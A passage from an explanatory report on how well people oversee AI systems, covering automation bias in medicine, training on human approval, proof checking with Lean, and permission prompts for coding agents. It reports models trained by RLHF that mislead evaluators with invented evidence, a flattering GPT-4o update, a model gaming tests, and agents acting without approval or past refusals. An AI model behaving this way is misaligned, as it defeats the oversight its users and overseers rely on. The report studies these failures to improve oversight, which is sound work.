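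The researchers observed a change over time and did not randomly assign doctors to use AI, so something else may have caused the fall. Patients in the later months may have had fewer adenomas to find. The centres were also busier, with 1,382 examinations in the three months after AI arrived, including those that used it, and tired doctors might miss more. A group of doctors who never received AI would have helped rule out these explanations. Sánchez considers the result a signal from a single study that needs confirmation.

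Even if AI caused the fall, the doctors may have kept their skill but got used to waiting for a mark on the screen, and so searched less actively without the AI. A changed habit might be easier to reverse than a lost skill, but three months of data aren't enough to tell which occurred.

AI can still improve a doctor's results while the doctor is using it. In a trial of 685 patients that Sánchez reviews, it raised the detection rate from 40.4% to 54.8%. A loss of unaided skill would matter when the AI is unavailable or when the doctor has to notice something it missed.

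New staff, by contrast, might never acquire the skill. The radiologists who best resisted wrong suggestions had spent years reading images, much of that time presumably without AI. The World Economic Forum article describes a lawyer who spends two years reviewing contracts drafted by AI and writes none herself. The article suggests regular practice without the system, as pilots do without the autopilot. Bainbridge gave similar advice, but the article doesn't measure how much practice is enough.

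### Remedies and their measured effects

An organisation can ask reviewers to record their own judgement before they see the AI's answer. This is a form of cognitive forcing, a design that makes people think before they accept advice. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites earlier research which found that cognitive forcing reduces over-reliance. In one such experiment, *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested three designs on 199 people. One made people decide before they saw the AI's recommendation, another made them wait for it, and the third showed it only on request. As a group, these designs reduced over-reliance more than explanations of the AI's reasoning did. But people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most, which suggests that busy staff would look for ways around them.

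Judging first also takes longer, because the reviewer has to do the task before she checks the system's work. A hospital could limit this to difficult cases or a random sample. It can also use the recorded judgements to measure the bias. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists, describes a way to count how often people abandon a correct first answer after seeing wrong advice. If a doctor gets 80 of 100 cases right on her own and changes 12 of those answers to match the AI's mistakes, the hospital can attribute 12 errors to the advice. It can also count the wrong answers that the AI helped her correct.

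Showing reviewers an explanation is a less dependable remedy. *Trusting the Tool* cites research in which explanations increased over-reliance, and other work in which they reduced it when checking the answer was easier than solving the problem alone. The format also matters. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* tested several formats on 101 radiologists. According to *LLM Reasoning Format Shapes Radiology Accuracy*, a trade-press account of the experiment, step-by-step reasoning improved their accuracy most, while lists of possible diagnoses made them more likely to follow wrong advice.

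An interface can also direct attention to doubtful answers. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 72 doctors trained in AI. All could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1 on six cases, three of which contained planted errors. Half of the doctors also saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a numerical rating with a red, amber or green light. These doctors scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

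The confidence interval ranges from a slight benefit to a large one. The trial also can't separate the effect of the benchmark figure from that of the traffic light. The light was based on ratings from three other language models, so it gave the doctors new information about each answer as well as a prompt to be careful. A green light on a wrong answer might mislead them further.

#### Planted errors

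None of these designs measures how many errors a particular reviewer misses in normal work. The organisation can find out by planting errors in that work and counting how many the reviewer misses. Airports do this by inserting images of weapons into X-rays of real luggage and recording whether the screener reports them.

If a reviewer catches 70 of 100 planted errors, her estimated hit rate is 70%, with a standard error of √(0.7 × 0.3 / 100), or 4.6 points. With 20 planted errors, the standard error is about ten points, which is too large to tell a good reviewer from a mediocre one. Waiting for real errors would take much longer, because at an error rate of 0.2% the system would have to produce 50,000 outputs before the reviewer saw 100 errors, and the organisation might never learn about the ones she missed.

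Planting errors also makes the search more rewarding. In the earlier example of 10,000 outputs with 20 real errors, adding 100 planted ones would raise the share of flags that are correct from about 3% to 14% at the same hit and false-alarm rates. Wolfe and colleagues similarly found in 2007 that short practice sessions with frequent targets and full feedback helped volunteers keep reporting targets after those became rare again.

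Planted errors have to resemble real ones. A reviewer who learns to spot crude fakes may catch 95% of them and still miss subtle real mistakes. Contextual errors are especially hard to imitate, because whoever plants them has to know the situation as well as the reviewer does. The organisation must also remove every planted error before anyone acts on it.

#### Workload

Reviewers need enough time to check the work. In workshops run by Faas and colleagues, participants had 20 minutes to review an AI system's marks for 82 student answers, or less than 15 seconds each. They often tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They had a better experience when they focused on borderline cases or the kinds of answer the AI tended to mark too generously.

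Parasuraman and Manzey found that complacency appears when other tasks compete for attention, which supports giving reviewers less to do at once. *Stuck on Suggestions* notes that studies disagree on whether time pressure increases automation bias, perhaps because the effect depends on the task. Some regulators limit workloads anyway. In the United States, federal rules allow a technician to examine at most 100 cervical smear slides in 24 hours.

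No single workload limit would suit every kind of review, and people who approve an AI agent's actions can face hundreds of quick requests in one sitting. An organisation could find a limit for its own work by planting errors and measuring how many reviewers catch at different workloads. If they catch 75% at 40 cases a day and 50% at 80, and errors are equally common at both workloads, doubling the cases increases the number of planted errors caught per day by only a third and makes the check on each case less reliable.

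### Ben Green's case against oversight policies

Governments often respond to worries about an algorithm by requiring a person to oversee it. Ben Green examined 41 such policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) and argued that the evidence suggests people can't do the job these policies give them. They often fail to spot bad recommendations, and their overrides can make decisions less accurate or less fair.

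Green's second objection is that the policies can make unreliable algorithms look safe. A government may accept that an algorithm is too unreliable to decide alone, but allow it because an official will review its output. Even an ineffective reviewer then gives the agency a reason to use a system it might otherwise have rejected, and she can end up taking the blame when something goes wrong.

He proposed reversing the burden of proof. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that the planned oversight works. The public or its representatives would then have a chance to review and approve the plan before the agency adopted the system.

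Gaube and colleagues share part of this concern, warning that badly designed oversight can create an illusion of control by giving people responsibility for harm they have no power to prevent. But they treat these failures as reasons to design oversight better, with suitable interfaces, enough time and clear duties, and to judge it by how much harm it prevents. Several findings support this view. Qazi and colleagues improved doctors' reasoning with a change to the screen, and the MASAI trial showed that radiologists and AI could work well together before anyone decided how widely to use the arrangement.

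Green also wants evidence that oversight works, so the practical disagreement is over what an agency should do without it. He thinks the agency should not use the system yet, whereas someone more hopeful about design might let it start with a reviewer in place and improve the process later. Automation bias is a good reason to side with Green. Missed errors leave few traces, so an agency that starts without measuring what share of errors reviewers catch may see nothing that needs improving.

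Measuring how well reviewers catch errors can't settle whether the system should exist. Suppose a benefits office uses a program that selects claimants for fraud investigation partly by neighbourhood. Tests with planted errors might show that reviewers catch 95% of cases where the program misread a claimant's file. The reviewers would still be approving investigations of people partly because of where they live, and the high catch rate would make the program easier to defend.

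## Judging work the reviewer does not fully understand

A radiologist who accepts a wrong rating for a mammogram could often have caught the mistake by relying on her own reading. Other reviewers can't tell whether an output is right even when they pay full attention, because they lack the knowledge or time to check it. A programmer may not know the library a piece of code uses, and a mathematician may need months to follow a long proof.

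### How training can reward persuasive mistakes

Developers often base reinforcement learning on human approval, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate a sample of a language model's answers. Having people rate every answer would cost too much, so developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict the ratings. The language model then learns to write answers that the reward model scores highly.

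Training a model on human approval can go wrong when reviewers approve some wrong answers. Suppose they approve 90% of correct answers, 40% of wrong answers that are well argued and 10% of wrong answers that are badly argued. A model that gets 50 of 100 questions right and argues badly for its other answers earns 50 approvals. If it learns to answer ten more questions correctly, it earns 58. If it instead learns to argue well for its 50 wrong answers, it earns 65. Training then favours better arguments over better answers, unless arguing well is much harder to learn, and this can happen without anyone intending it or the model wanting to deceive.

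*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether this happens under ordinary training. People judged the outputs of small language models before and after RLHF.

In the first task, 35 people had three minutes to decide which of two answers to a question about a long passage was correct. They could see the passage and the model's argument for its answer. In the second task, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and they could run their own tests on it. Both groups earned more money for correct judgements.

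For the reading task, the researchers tried two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of similar arguments and the other on the general preferences of users who compare chatbots on a public website. For the programming task, they had too few human ratings to train a reward model, so they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests for each problem. They chose this reward because a pilot study had shown that people mostly judged programs by running a few simple tests.

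| Task and reward | Mistaken judgements, before and after RLHF | Wrong outputs approved, before and after RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of similar arguments | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Reading, general chatbot preferences | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

People approved the trained models' outputs 6 to 14 percentage points more often, although the outputs were barely more accurate. With the first reward model, their judgements were wrong more than half the time. In the programming task, the students' hit rate fell from about 70% to 52%.

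The students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests, so they had not become careless. But those programs were harder to read, and wrong ones could pass every test a student wrote. In the reading task, the trained models invented more convincing evidence, picked out misleading quotations and contradicted themselves less.

The time limits probably made the problem worse. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (roughly 3,700 words), which most people can't read in three minutes. Evaluators therefore had to rely on the model's argument, and Wen and colleagues did not test whether more time would have protected them. The programming reward also made the result fairly likely, because it depended only on passing two easy tests. Models trained on actual correctness misled people far less often, which suggests that the flawed reward was the cause.

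The best-known later case of training on approval going wrong is OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, which made the model flatter users. Flattery is easier to recognise than a subtle error in a program, however. Developers can also train models on automatic checks of correctness, which removes the incentive to persuade people. A model may then exploit gaps in the checks, as GPT-5.6 Sol did when METR tested it.

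### Written critiques

In assisted review, a model helps a person judge an output, but the person makes the decision. In the simplest form, the model writes a list of possible faults.

OpenAI built such an assistant for code, called CriticGPT, and trained it to write critiques that contractors would rate highly. The contractors might not have been able to tell a good critique from a bad one, so OpenAI first paid them to insert subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written and to describe each bug. They then rated several critiques of the altered code, and because they knew where the bug was, they could see whether a critique had found it (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024, *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*).

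In one task, ChatGPT had to write a function that opens only files inside a folder called "/safedir". Its code checked whether a file's full address began with those characters, so it would also have opened files in a folder called "/safedir-old". A programmer could easily miss this bug, but can quickly confirm it once a critic points it out.

CriticGPT caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than contractors reviewing the code unaided, even though the contractors had a median of five years' Python experience and spent about 50 minutes on each review. On code with errors that ChatGPT had made by itself, raters preferred model-written critiques to human ones 63% of the time. McAleese and colleagues think the contractors did worse mainly because they made fewer comments, and also because they sometimes didn't know the relevant library.

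But CriticGPT also invented bugs and raised trivial complaints much more often than people did. Longer critiques listed more bugs, both real and invented. When contractors edited CriticGPT's comments, they caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT alone and reported fewer invented ones, though still more than unaided contractors. They often deleted comments and less often added any, so they helped mainly by removing false claims. Seeing CriticGPT's comments first may have discouraged them from looking for other problems.

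CriticGPT also reviewed answers that a contractor had rated "flawless". Contractors who read its critiques agreed in 24% of cases that it had found a problem serious enough to lower the rating substantially. Without critiques, a second contractor gave similarly low ratings to only 6% of "flawless" answers. The two figures aren't fully comparable, because the 24% seems to cover only answers where CriticGPT had reported a problem. Some critiques may also have persuaded contractors to be too harsh.

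### Debate between models

A critique gives the reviewer only one side. In a debate, two models defend opposing answers and attack each other's arguments before a human judge. The models look for each other's mistakes, so the judge only has to settle the points in dispute. If one model quotes a misleading sentence from a long report, the other can quote the paragraph that contradicts it.

Persuasive models may be less dangerous when they have an opponent. McAleese and colleagues cite earlier work in which judges tended to be more accurate when the debating models were more persuasive. Wen and colleagues used the same collection of reading questions and found that persuasive arguments misled people.

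These experiments mostly used multiple-choice questions about short science-fiction stories that the judges had not read. One of the options was always correct, and the evidence was in the text. Debate may help less when both models are wrong or both miss the decisive objection. It also depends on false claims being easier to expose than to defend, which may not be true if the judge can't follow the disputed point.

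### What a proof checker settles

Mathematicians have a stronger aid than critiques or debates. Lean is a programming language in which a person or an AI system can write a theorem and its proof. A program checks that every step follows. If the proof passes and contains no extra assumptions or placeholders for missing steps, the theorem as written in Lean holds. The reader doesn't have to understand the proof or trust whoever wrote it.

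The reviewer still has to check that the formal statement means what its author intended. Suppose someone wants to prove that there are infinitely many pairs of primes that differ by two, such as 11 and 13. A correct formal statement is that for every number N there is a prime p greater than N such that p + 2 is also prime. If the author forgets "greater than N", the statement is trivially true, because p = 3 always works. Lean would accept a short proof, and a famous open problem would seem to be solved.

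Experts can miss mistakes when they translate theorems into formal language, even when the translations are reviewed. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026) describes how people translated 50 theorems from a leading journal into Lean and reviewed the translations. AI models then found errors in 11 of the translations, which the team confirmed and fixed. Seven of the published theorems also turned out to be false as written because an assumption was missing, though most of the missing assumptions were trivial. FormalConjectures, a larger collection with 3,604 formal statements, had merged 511 fixes for mistranslations by October 2026.

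This is good evidence that an AI assistant can improve on careful human review, at least for short statements that people can recheck once they know where to look. The statements that people have to audit are also usually a small fraction of the machine-checked proof. *Studying proof data with proof theory* (2026) cites an analysis that found this in another release of AI-written results.

In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, published a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had written with Claude in 17 million lines of Lean. According to Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics' greatest challenge*, two independent groups of Lean specialists confirmed the result a day later. Nobody could have read 17 million lines in that time, and mathematicians still had to figure out how the proof worked and whether it contained new ideas.

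#### When the paper and the formal proof differ

A Lean proof that comes with a paper doesn't necessarily verify the paper's own argument. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave GPT-6 Astra a faulty proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1, and asked it to write the argument in Lean. The faulty proof factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is wrong because at x = 0 it gives −1 instead of 1. The model returned a valid Lean proof that used the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1). Someone who knew only that the Lean version had passed might conclude that the original argument was sound.

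Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. In one step, OpenAI's written proof bounds the derivatives of one function using four further derivatives of another, while the closest Lean theorem needs five and so proves a weaker result. In another step, the written proof and the Lean code differ in both the bound and the argument for it. Bastounis and colleagues don't claim that the written proof is wrong. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs.

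A mathematician who only wants to know whether the theorem is true can therefore rely on the Lean proof, provided the final statement is right. Anyone who wants to reuse an intermediate step from the paper has to check that step separately.

Bastounis and colleagues also argue that translating mathematical text faithfully is, in general, harder than the halting problem, a task that no computer program can solve for every input. Their claim is about handling every possible text, including very ambiguous ones, so it doesn't rule out a faithful translation of a particular paper.

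### What mathematicians found in the 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems and sorted the manuscripts into 372 families of related results. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI claimed to have fully solved 63% of the 372 problems and special cases of another 27%. About 42% of the main results came with a complete Lean proof. Four days after the release, Leech and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems.

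OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts a day after releasing them. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that OpenAI also revised 14 others, for reasons ranging from faulty proofs to an outdated citation.

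Accounts differ on who found the problems. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that OpenAI credited an internal audit, while Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that experts found the error behind the withdrawals. The 17 withdrawn or revised manuscripts make up 2.4% of the release, but this is a poor estimate of the true error rate because mathematicians had barely begun to read the rest.

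The manuscripts are slow to read. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 in his own field, number theory. He considered only seven relevant, and only one had a Lean proof, Infobae reports. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University said he would probably have deleted some of the manuscripts if a stranger had emailed them to him. Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile thought the ones he read cited other people's work better. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be right or fixable, but thinks some proofs without Lean versions contain errors, possibly serious ones.

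In *What the Machine Invented*, Xie (2026) examined 38 of the 372 families for new lemmas and techniques and left their validity for later study. Such a review can help mathematicians decide what to read first, but an ingenious technique may still rest on a false step.

### AI checkers for proofs without Lean versions

Where there is no Lean proof, mathematicians can ask an AI checker such as OSVerify for a critique. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026), which presents OSVerify, reports that it found nontrivial mistakes in all 11 of the OpenAI preprints it reviewed, each of which claimed to solve a central problem. According to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026), experts confirmed the mistakes, but the main conclusions survived revision. The mistakes could still have misled readers who reused a faulty step in their own work.

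The same work describes a draft proof of the Manin constant conjecture, which had been open for more than 55 years. Twelve rounds of checks with leading models from Anthropic and OpenAI found no error. OSVerify, running on an older OpenAI model, then found one that affected three places. If each round had an independent 30% chance of catching the error, all twelve would miss it only about 1.4% of the time. So the checks probably shared a weakness, although people are also more likely to report a case this surprising than one in which the first check found the error.

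AI checkers also raise false alarms, but experts can often dismiss them. In *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026), two mathematically trained co-authors reviewed 29 errors that an AI checker had reported in AI-written proofs. They confirmed 26 and rejected three in which the checker had objected that a proof omitted a case the theorem didn't require.

An assistant's false alarm is therefore less dangerous than its silence if the reviewer knows enough to check the alarm, because it points her to a particular step. The doctors who followed GPT-4o's planted errors show what can happen when a reviewer accepts a specific claim without checking it. When the assistant reports nothing, she must either read the whole proof or trust the assistant's result. *Kac's Walk on Rotation Matrices Mixes in Θ(n^2) Steps* (2026) presents a proof developed with AI and treats a passed AI audit as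 a reason for further checking. Its author published the proof as a preliminary report because no person had yet fully audited it.

### Work that is easier to check than to produce

Checking is easier than producing when the answer comes with something a reviewer can test. Finding the factors of 8,051 takes trial and error, but confirming that 83 × 97 = 8,051 takes one multiplication. The same is true of a complete Lean proof of a clear statement, or a bug report that includes an input that makes the program fail. Counterexamples are often easy to check too, since one case is enough to refute a general claim. But only 78 of OpenAI's 372 results were counterexamples, according to Leech and colleagues. Most were general proofs, where an error in any step could matter.

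It is much harder to confirm that nothing is wrong, as the students who tested programs for Wen and colleagues found. Similarly, a reviewer can quickly check that each sentence in a summary matches a passage in the original, but must read the whole original to know whether the summary left out something important.

Experts who read unformalised proofs face this difficulty throughout the proof. In February 2026, OpenAI tried its model on First Proof, a set of ten research-level problems, and wrote in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that correctness was hard to establish without expert review. OpenAI had considered one attempt likely to be correct but had to reassess it after experts and others criticised it, according to *A Human Audit of OpenAIs AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (2026).

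A correct proof can also have faults that Lean doesn't check for. When OpenAI published ten AI-generated proofs in August 2026, experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting proofs used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them. Reviewers also need expertise to notice important results. In a long OpenAI preprint on matrix multiplication, Or Zamir and Ryan Williams spotted an intermediate result that would itself be a major advance in computer science if correct. OpenAI had not announced this result, and its Lean proof did not fully cover it, as Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves 50-year-old computer science problem* reports.

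Some work can't be tested quickly. If an AI system recommends a ten-year energy policy, officials can check its figures, but they can't see the policy's results before deciding whether to adopt it. They have to judge how convincing the reasoning is, and training on human approval can make the reasoning more convincing without making the advice better.

An organisation can make some work easier to check by asking for evidence the reviewer can verify, such as an exact quotation for each claim about a contract. The reviewer should then look for clauses that count against the claim, because an accurate quotation can still be misleading. She could ask a second model to argue the opposite case and find those clauses, but she would still have to read the contract to be sure that neither model had missed one.

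## Approving an AI agent's actions one at a time

A person supervising an AI agent often has to judge each step before the agent takes it, without knowing what the later steps will be, unlike someone reviewing a finished contract or proof. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) examined 21 agent systems already in use and found that 15 asked people to approve actions while the agent was working. A permission prompt stops the agent from acting until a person agrees, but how much protection this gives depends on what the prompt shows and how many prompts the person has to answer.

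### How a permission prompt works

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to fix a failing test, and the agent proposes a command that deletes a folder of old files. The software that runs the agent holds the command and checks it against the developer's settings. If no setting covers it, the software shows her a prompt with the command and perhaps a short description. She can allow the command once, refuse it or, in some tools, edit it first. She can also choose an option such as "always allow", which creates a standing rule that lets similar commands through without a prompt.

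A standing rule often covers more than the developer had in mind. If she allows all Python commands so that the agent can run one harmless script, she also allows any other script it might write. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that about half of the active command-line users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, had written a standing rule for shell commands by June 2026. Many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything.

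Refusals can be unclear too. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes a developer who refused several requests from a coding agent. The agent stopped asking but carried on with the task, and the developer couldn't tell whether its new approach respected the refusals. Clicking "deny" can mean either "don't use this command" or "don't do this at all".

### Five commercial agents compared

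Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, tried out five agents from Anthropic and OpenAI in May and June 2026.

| Agent | When it asked for approval | Limits on the user's control |
|---|---|---|
| Claude (chatbot) | The user set each permission to "Always allow", "Needs approval" or "Blocked" | Under "Needs approval", Claude sometimes went ahead without a prompt, for example to draft an email |
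| Claude Cowork (desktop agent) | It asked for access to a folder, for example to read or delete files | The user could not withdraw access from a session, even after closing and reopening it |
| ChatGPT, chat mode | It asked before every action that needed permission | The user could not approve anything in advance |
| ChatGPT, agent mode (controls a remote browser) | It had no permission settings for the browser | It opened Gmail freely, which needed permission in chat mode |
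| Codex (coding agent) | It asked by default, but the user could have a model review actions instead | The model's review applied to every tool in the session or to none |

Most of these products either prompted users often or gave them very little control. Michael and Roesner also reviewed 21 permission system designs, mostly from academic papers, and found that none fully combined low user effort with precisely defined rules and predictable enforcement.

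The researchers could not see the products' internal code, so they had to infer how the agents made some decisions. The products also change quickly. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that automated review would become the default for new sessions in most Claude apps on several of its plans.

### What the prompt leaves out

Even a careful person can approve a harmful action if the approval prompt doesn't show what makes it harmful. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to send an outside auditor only summary totals. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file and, several steps later, asks to send that file to the auditor. The user has approved the auditor as a recipient, and the file name looks ordinary. Only someone who knows where the file's contents came from can see that sending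 it would break the instruction.

Hossain and colleagues tested four kinds of prompt on 80 unpaid volunteers. Each volunteer used one kind and decided whether to approve 12 requests, half of which broke the user's instructions.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median decision time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
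| The exact details of the action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Those details, the user's instruction and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same information, with the relevant steps linked to their combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

People approved fewer unsafe requests when they had more information, though they also took longer and refused slightly more safe ones. Linking the steps had a less certain benefit. After statistical adjustment, it lowered unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points compared with the plain log, but the 95% credible interval ran from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8.

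The volunteers judged invented tasks, and users who had written the instruction themselves might notice more violations. But half of the requests in the experiment were unsafe. Unsafe requests are probably much rarer in ordinary work, and people tend to miss more problems when problems are rare.

### How many people the approvals need

If a company runs N agents that each take a actions an hour, a share q of those actions needs approval and each approval takes t minutes, the number of people who must do nothing but review is

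N × a × q × t / 60

If 50 agents each take 20 actions an hour, they take 1,000 actions an hour in total. If a tenth of these need approval at two minutes each, the reviews take 200 minutes for every hour the agents run, which is full-time work for more than three people. A fourth reviewer would leave some time for breaks, but agents would still have to wait whenever several requests arrived together.

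If the company assigns only one person, she has 36 seconds for each request instead of two minutes. If every action needed approval, she would have 3.6 seconds for each one.

The median decision times in Hossain and colleagues' experiment suggest that 100 requests would take her 55 to 64 minutes with the two most informative prompts, leaving no slack in the hour. With the short description, they would take only 27 minutes, but people shown that prompt approved more than half of the unsafe requests. The real times would probably be longer, because a few difficult requests can raise the average well above the median. The volunteers also made only 12 decisions each, while she would face 100 an hour all day.

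At two minutes per approval, one full-time reviewer can handle 15 of these agents. A company that wants to run 50 has to hire more reviewers or cut the number of approval requests. Otherwise, the reviewer will have to spend less time on each decision, and the company won't be able to see this in its approval records unless it logs how long each decision took.

Individual developers can face the same problem with a single agent. Wang and colleagues note that one request to reorganise a program's login code can trigger dozens of approval prompts, each interrupting the developer's other work.

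### How people respond to the prompts

Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026, then surveyed 115 others, of whom 107 answered the questions on permissions. Of the 107, 47.7% said they read permission requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them, and 20.6% said they approved them by default. A third also said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee had stopped worrying about the prompts because similar requests kept coming up, a pattern often called approval fatigue.

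In the survey, 76.6% of respondents said they looked more closely at requests to write files, delete them or gain extra privileges, and 63.6% said they did so when a request was unexpected. These figures may overstate how carefully people checked requests, because the researchers had no logs to check the answers against. The participants were also volunteers, who may have had stronger views on permissions than most users.

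In March 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of prompts. By August the company was reporting 97%, which it took as a sign that many users were accepting prompts without reading them.

A high approval rate can also mean that most requests were sound. Suppose ten of 1,000 requests are dangerous, and two developers each refuse 30, for an approval rate of 97%. The careful developer refuses the ten dangerous requests and another 20 that don't suit her. The careless developer refuses requests at random and will most likely let all ten dangerous ones through.

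Telling these developers apart requires knowing which requests were dangerous. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers, who knew only that they were in a coding study, and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command came early in a session and about 5% when it came after 50 or more prompts.

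This is stronger evidence of inattention than the approval rate, but it may overstate the problem. The testers worked in an artificial environment where a bad command could not damage anything they cared about. Those who got through 50 prompts may also have been the fastest clickers from the start, so fatigue might not explain the whole drop. Anthropic published the result to support its decision to let a model approve actions, so an independent replication would be valuable.

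Many users avoid the prompts. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips them, according to Anthropic. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports on an earlier Anthropic study in which new users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users did so more often. Experience could make people more tired of prompts or better at judging when an agent is safe to leave alone.

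*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 user reports of agents mishandling files. In 80 of them, the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the approval prompt showed a command without making clear what it would do to the files. Some reports are counted in both groups. The reports can't show how risky automatic approval is, because people rarely report sessions in which nothing went wrong.

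### Setting rules in advance

Users can reduce the number of approval prompts by deciding on whole categories of action before the agent starts. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested this on 113 people without a professional software background. They supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested.

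One group approved every action, and another relied on a model's review. People in a third group first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information. The rules cut the average number of prompts from 18.0 to 10.9, but the total time was not reliably lower once Yan included the time spent setting the rules.

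The people who set rules also blocked fewer of the unrequested actions, about 40% compared with about 60% in the group asked to approve each action (a 20.1-point difference, 95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). They had set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask", so most decisions still came back to them as prompts. Of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead, people had approved 133 when asked, and the other 15 had run under an "allow" rule.

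The experiment compared whole designs, so it can't show why people with rules approved more. They may have felt that the rules already protected them. A firm "never" rule would have blocked some of these actions, but it would also have blocked requested actions in the same category. An "allow" rule leaves the user unaware of any later actions it covers, including ones she would have refused.

### Approving a plan

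A developer can also approve the agent's plan once and let it carry out the steps. She then makes one decision instead of dozens, and it concerns the overall approach, where her knowledge of the project is most useful. Anthropic found that Claude Code users rejected 39% of the plans they saw, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Users evidently read the plans, although they may reject one because they prefer another approach, not because they found a mistake.

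Experienced developers were already working this way in 2025. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 of them that July and August. The researchers worked at Microsoft, as did 12 of the developers. The developers set limits for agents beforehand, drafted plans with them and reviewed the results afterwards, but rarely watched an agent while it worked. Dhanorkar and colleagues think this was because the developers mostly gave agents small, quick tasks, so the finding may not hold for the longer tasks that agents now take on.

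An approved plan doesn't show what the agent does afterwards. Several of the developers treated the plan as a faithful account of the agent's work, and one said he didn't care what it did in between. Another became more careful after an agent made an important technical decision, lost track of it hours later and made a different one in another part of the project. Either decision could have fitted a loosely worded plan.

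*The Oversight Fallacy*, a report by Passi and Singh for the research institute Data & Society, calls this problem the "goal-plan-execution gap". An agent can misread the goal when it makes the plan, then depart from the plan when it meets an error or missing data. The report draws on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory that tests agents on ordinary research tasks. Passi also worked on the interviews with developers, so the two studies are not fully independent, though they cover different professions.

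Checkpoints within the task can narrow the gap. Salerno and colleagues cite a study in which 48 participants preferred confirming intermediate steps to confirming only at the end. But each checkpoint interrupts the reviewer again, and the reviewer still doesn't see what happens between checkpoints.

### Prompting only for irreversible actions

Another approach is to let the agent do anything the user can easily undo and have the agent ask her about the rest. In the earlier example, if only 2% of the 1,000 actions needed approval, one person could spend two minutes reviewing each of those 20 actions, which would take 40 minutes of every hour.

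Anthropic says that Claude Code's automatic mode lets the agent read files without approval because reading changes nothing. The agent can also edit files inside the project, since developers can inspect the changes through version control, which keeps earlier versions. A model reviews other actions, such as shell commands and changes outside the project. For high-stakes infrastructure, Anthropic still recommends careful review by a person.

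How reversible an action is depends on more than its type. Deleting a file is a minor matter with a backup but may be a disaster without one. Salerno and colleagues suggest that prompts should state whether the user can undo the action and how. The software would have to judge reversibility correctly, because nobody would review an irreversible action it had wrongly classed as reversible.

Reading data can also cause harm that a backup can't undo, because a secret can't be taken back once it has left the company. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 98.1% of respondents were more willing to grant read-only access than other kinds, but 61.7% said they would never let an agent see sensitive data.

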